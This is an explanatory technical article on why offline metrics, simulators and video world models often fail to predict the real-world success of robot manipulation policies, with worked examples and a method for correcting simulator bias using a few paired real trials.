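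With 200 demonstrations, error and success had a correlation of +0.90 across the five rows, so policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on unedited recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

Part of this inversion comes from how Cowling calculated the error. Cowling averaged it over the steps each policy executes before its next observation, which is 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse further into the future, so ACT's error was bound to look worse. The comparison also has only five entries. But the unequal horizons can't explain why a policy with such a low error almost never succeeded.

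### The arm that never starts

The arm never left its resting position in 96% of that policy's rollouts, 47% of SmolVLA's, and none of ACT's or π0.5's.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the expert always started moving. The nearest they have is the short pause at the start of a recording, but the correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts gets them right.

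Cowling tested this explanation by cutting the pause out of the training recordings. In paired comparisons, Diffusion Policy's successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Its held-out error got slightly worse, although the two errors aren't strictly comparable because the edited and unedited recordings contain different frames. Lighting also contributed. In repeat tests with matching light, models trained on the unedited recordings started the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2.

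Once the arm moved, the error was much more informative. For SmolVLA, the error's correlation with success was −0.81 among the rollouts that started, but its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. The −0.81 covers all five dataset sizes, so the number of demonstrations may again explain much of it.

A comparison of SmolVLA and π0.5 supports the same conclusion. Both execute 50 steps at a time, so their offline errors are comparable, and with 200 demonstrations those errors were nearly equal (4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5). In rollouts where the arm started, their success rates were also close, at 71% and 73%. Over all rollouts, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%, because SmolVLA's arm often failed to start.

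Cowling proposes an offline test for this failure, but nobody has tried it on these checkpoints yet. The evaluator would show the policy the opening frames of a demonstration, with the arm at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

### Earlier cases of low error and poor behaviour

In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described a similar failure in self-driving cars, which they called the *inertia problem*. Cloned driving policies stopped and then failed to move off again. In their data, a stopped car usually stayed stopped. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, filmed at ten frames a second, and should move only in the last of the 300 frames. A policy that never moves gets 299 of them right, or 99.7%, but on the road it stays at the light for ever.

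The same year, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied the general problem, which they called *causal confusion*, where the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light predicts braking very well on recordings, including held-out ones. But when the policy drives, the light only comes on after it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. De Haan and colleagues needed information from outside the recordings to find out which cues mattered, which they got by running the policy or asking the expert.

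In 2020, Chuan Wen and colleagues studied policies that see several past observations. Such a policy can work out the expert's last action and repeat it, which gives a low offline error because actions usually change slowly. To prevent this, they trained the network to discard information about the previous action.

Many current policies take only the latest observation as input, which removes the easiest way to copy the last action. But a single observation can still show that the arm is at rest, and Cowling suggests that the policies learned to keep a resting arm at rest. The success of the edited recordings supports this.

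The time structure of recorded human actions also makes action error harder to interpret. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that on LIBERO-90 a policy predicted the expert's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, not from the current one. They state that they use validation error to study how well a policy fits the data, not as a stand-in for success.

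### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

*Validation loss* is the training objective calculated on held-out demonstrations. For ACT, it is an action error. For diffusion and flow policies, it measures how well the network removes noise added to a recorded action, averaged over all noise levels.

The average validation loss can rise while the policy improves. A memorising network falls back on recorded actions, and in an unfamiliar frame the correct action isn't among them, so the loss rises. The fully denoised action may still suit the scene better than before. In Cowling's runs, the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every dataset size, so stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its training. The loss then rose to between two and five times its minimum, while the action error fell by up to 29%.

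Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, fine-tuned π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares and tested each model in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, but no model succeeded before about 4,000. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have meant using one with no successes. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had reached 10%.

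Action error didn't separate the models any better. After about 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. Kripner and Straka measured the errors before a final *cool-down*, in which the learning rate falls to zero over the last tenth of training, and the success rates after it. The cool-down raised one model's success rate from 29% to 60%, but every dataset size had the same cool-down, so it doesn't easily explain a 40-point spread.

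Cowling still recommends action error for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs. For ACT, the error levelled off within the first 40% of training. The advice is based only on offline curves, because Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot.

### Counting only the moments that matter

A gripper that is a few millimetres off when grasping a chess king knocks it over, but once it holds the king it can carry it along many different paths. Averaging offline error over the whole recording weights every step equally, so the carrying usually counts for more than the grasp because it takes longer.

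*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures offline error only during the steps that decide the outcome, such as grasping, inserting or aligning. An AI agent marks these intervals in each recording. The method also allows for small differences in timing and smooths the predictions as the robot's controller would.

Across 27 simulated checkpoints, success had a correlation of −0.61 with ordinary error and −0.87 with Huang and colleagues' measure. When only the amount of training data varied, the correlation with ordinary error had the wrong sign, at +0.90, while Huang and colleagues' measure gave −0.70. Cowling, by contrast, found that ordinary error fell with more data.

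They then tested both measures outside the training conditions:

| Test condition | Error over the whole recording (ρ) | Error in critical intervals (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the trained area | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Five tasks not in the training data | −0.36 | −0.69 |

This is the best evidence that offline error can help under changed conditions, but the method needs demonstrations recorded in those conditions. It is also better at ranking policies than at identifying the best one. On the new tasks, the policy with the lowest critical error was 12 points worse than the best policy.

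On a real robot, the correlations were strong for pouring water, where the same people had recorded the training and validation data. They were weaker and less consistent for folding a towel and unplugging a cable, where different people had recorded the two sets. In that case, a policy can do the task well and still have a high error because its style differs from the validation operator's. Each real-robot comparison also had only four policies, too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

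A larger search, reported in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026), was more discouraging. It tested 281 policies for picking up and inserting a network cable in about 1,700 real trials. The researchers compared 67 offline measures with success, corrected for the number of comparisons, and rejected any correlation that changed sign when they left out a single policy. Five measures passed these tests, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80, but only for insertion by one type of policy. None passed for picking up the connector. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted path is, and they are so closely correlated that they amount to one measure.

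Evaluators can use smoothness to shorten a list of similar policies before robot testing, as Abbas and colleagues suggest. But a policy that predicted no movement would have the shortest and smoothest path possible, so evaluators should first check that each policy moves the arm.

### Simulators matched to real scenes

In a simulator, the policy's actions affect its later observations, so failures such as an arm that never starts moving can appear. However, simulated images and physics differ from real ones.

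SIMPLER reduces the difference between simulation and reality for policies trained on real recordings. It puts photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene, adjusts the textures of the simulated objects and arm to match, and tunes the simulated arm's controller to follow commands much as the real arm does. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success over more than 1,500 paired evaluations, with two robots and eight families of tasks.

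SIMPLER also tracked how much each kind of change in conditions, including changes to the texture of the arm, lowered success rates on the real robot. This held for policies trained with and without artificially varied images.

These results apply to policies that have never trained in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues trained a small policy on demonstrations generated near SimplerEnv's test states. It scored 95% in SimplerEnv, but that score gives no indication of how it would do on a real arm.

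Newer policies and scenes have been harder to match in simulation. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a poor correlation between simulated and real results for leading general-purpose policies. Its method builds simulated scenes from short videos of real places and gives each policy some extra training on simulated data, so that it doesn't fail on unfamiliar-looking images. It reports a strong correlation after this training, but the evaluator is then testing a slightly different policy from the one that will run on the robot.

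Another scene generator, *SimFoundry* (2026), shows how a simulator can rank policies correctly while getting the success rates badly wrong:

| Task | | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | Real | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| | Simulated | 34% | 64% | 0% |
| Storing a marker | Real | 48% | 60% | 32% |
| | Simulated | 4% | 20% | 0% |

For stacking dishes, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is zero and the Pearson correlation (r) is 0.88. Someone could use these simulator results to choose the better policy, but not to check whether a policy works 90% of the time. Two policies that never failed on the real robot also had success rates 30 percentage points apart in simulation.

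Simulation can also overestimate success rates. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robot pushed it out of place. *SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to the real robot, but this is a safe assumption only when the differences are large. For example, if policy A really succeeds 50% of the time and policy B 65%, a simulator that adds 31 points to A and 9 to B would show A ahead, 81% to 74%.

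### World models as evaluators

Building a simulated scene takes work for every new object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. A world model learns from video instead. The evaluator gives it a starting image and the policy chooses actions. The world model generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the policy completed the task.

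*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest matches with real results so far. It covers six policies from RoboArena, each with the same 90 real sessions. For every session, the paper's world model generated a video from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the video. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at r = 0.983 and were off by 2.4 points on average. The MMRV of 0.002 came from a single predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

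With six policies, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. That is good evidence that the world model can separate strong policies from weak ones on this kind of robot, for which it had about 45,000 training recordings.

A high correlation (r) between a substitute's scores and real success rates is much weaker evidence about small differences between policies than about large ones, because a wide spread of policies produces a high r almost by itself. Suppose six policies succeed 10%, 12%, 14%, 60%, 62% and 64% of the time on the robot, and a substitute gives 14%, 12%, 10%, 64%, 62% and 60%. The substitute ranks 6 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, yet r is 0.99.

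The experiment still needed the robot, because the actions came from real sessions in which each policy responded to real images. If the world model replaced the robot, the policy would respond to generated images, and errors in those images could change its next action. Tu and colleagues also didn't change one condition at a time, so the overall correlation can't show whether the world model would predict that a policy fails when a cup moves by 5 cm.

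World models often show success where the robot would fail, partly because most robot recordings are of successful attempts. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline models generated completed tasks after failed grasps, mostly for policies that rarely succeed. When *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, its world model greatly overestimated the policy's success. This is a serious weakness in an evaluator, because a bad policy's actions are unlike those in the recordings.

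One remedy is to train the world model on the robot's own attempts. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on recordings of a robot playing autonomously with objects, and the model's predictions correlated with real success at 0.88 across policies that failed in varied ways.

The judge can also add errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its AI judge was more lenient than people and sometimes gave top marks to videos in which almost nothing in the scene had changed, so a policy that never moved the arm could pass.

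A world model's settings can change how it ranks policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models that generated video in only two sampling steps ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real-world order.

### World models under changed conditions

The broadest real-world test is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), in which Google DeepMind researchers compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up, then physically recreated the edited scenes.

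The video model correctly predicted that, for the strongest policy, the toys would reduce success least, the cloth more and the new objects most (MMRV 0.06, r = 0.86). It also predicted the differences between five policies well when the background changed or a toy appeared, but its predictions were less useful for new objects, where every policy did badly. The predicted success rates were too low throughout, each rollout lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos.

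World models have more trouble predicting how a policy will perform when the objects are moved. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of conditions in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size lowers a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They found 60 such pairs in the RoboTwin simulator and tested whether seven world models would predict the drop. They compared the predictions with results from RoboTwin, not from a real robot.

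The world models predicted too small a change in success rate in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one case, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was rotated another 20°. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

The best model for each kind of change correctly predicted whether success rose or fell 69% of the time for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Rerunning the simulator gave the right direction at least 95% of the time, so chance explains little of the models' error. These pairs lie where success changes most steeply, so the figures describe the hardest cases, not an average test. These cases also distinguish a policy that recalls a motion from one that adapts, and a world model that understates the drops in success would make the two look alike.

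*GroundedDream* (2026) suggests that training can fix at least some of this. It moved the target bowl in two simulated tasks and kept everything else the same. An ordinary world model's estimates of success were off by 12 points for familiar positions and 28 points for unfamiliar ones. A version trained to match the simulator's physical behaviour was off by 6 points for both. These results don't show whether the method would work as well on a real robot.

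### Correcting a substitute with a few real trials

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a substitute and the robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses simulation to give assurances about real performance even when the simulator is inaccurate. The idea is to run many simulated trials, repeat a few of them on the robot, and use the pairs to correct the simulator's bias:

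estimate = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Here each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With many simulated trials, the uncertainty depends mostly on how much the difference between paired results varies.

Suppose the policy succeeds in half of real trials, so a single real result has a variance of 0.25. If the simulator agrees with the robot in 90% of pairs, and every disagreement is a simulated success that failed in reality, the difference between the simulated and real results has a variance of 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. Twenty pairs then give about as much precision as 20 × 0.25/0.09 = 56 real trials alone. If the simulator and robot agree in only 56% of pairs, the lowest figure in *SO-101 Bench*, the variance is at least 0.44 − 0.44² = 0.246, and the simulator saves almost no real trials.

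Each policy needs its own correction, since the simulator's bias in *SO-101 Bench* differed by up to 22 points between policies. The paired trials also have to come from the conditions that the claim covers. A correction measured with the bowl in familiar positions would have been badly wrong for *GroundedDream*'s ordinary world model once the bowl moved. If the claim is that a policy copes with moved objects, the evaluator should run the few real trials with moved objects.
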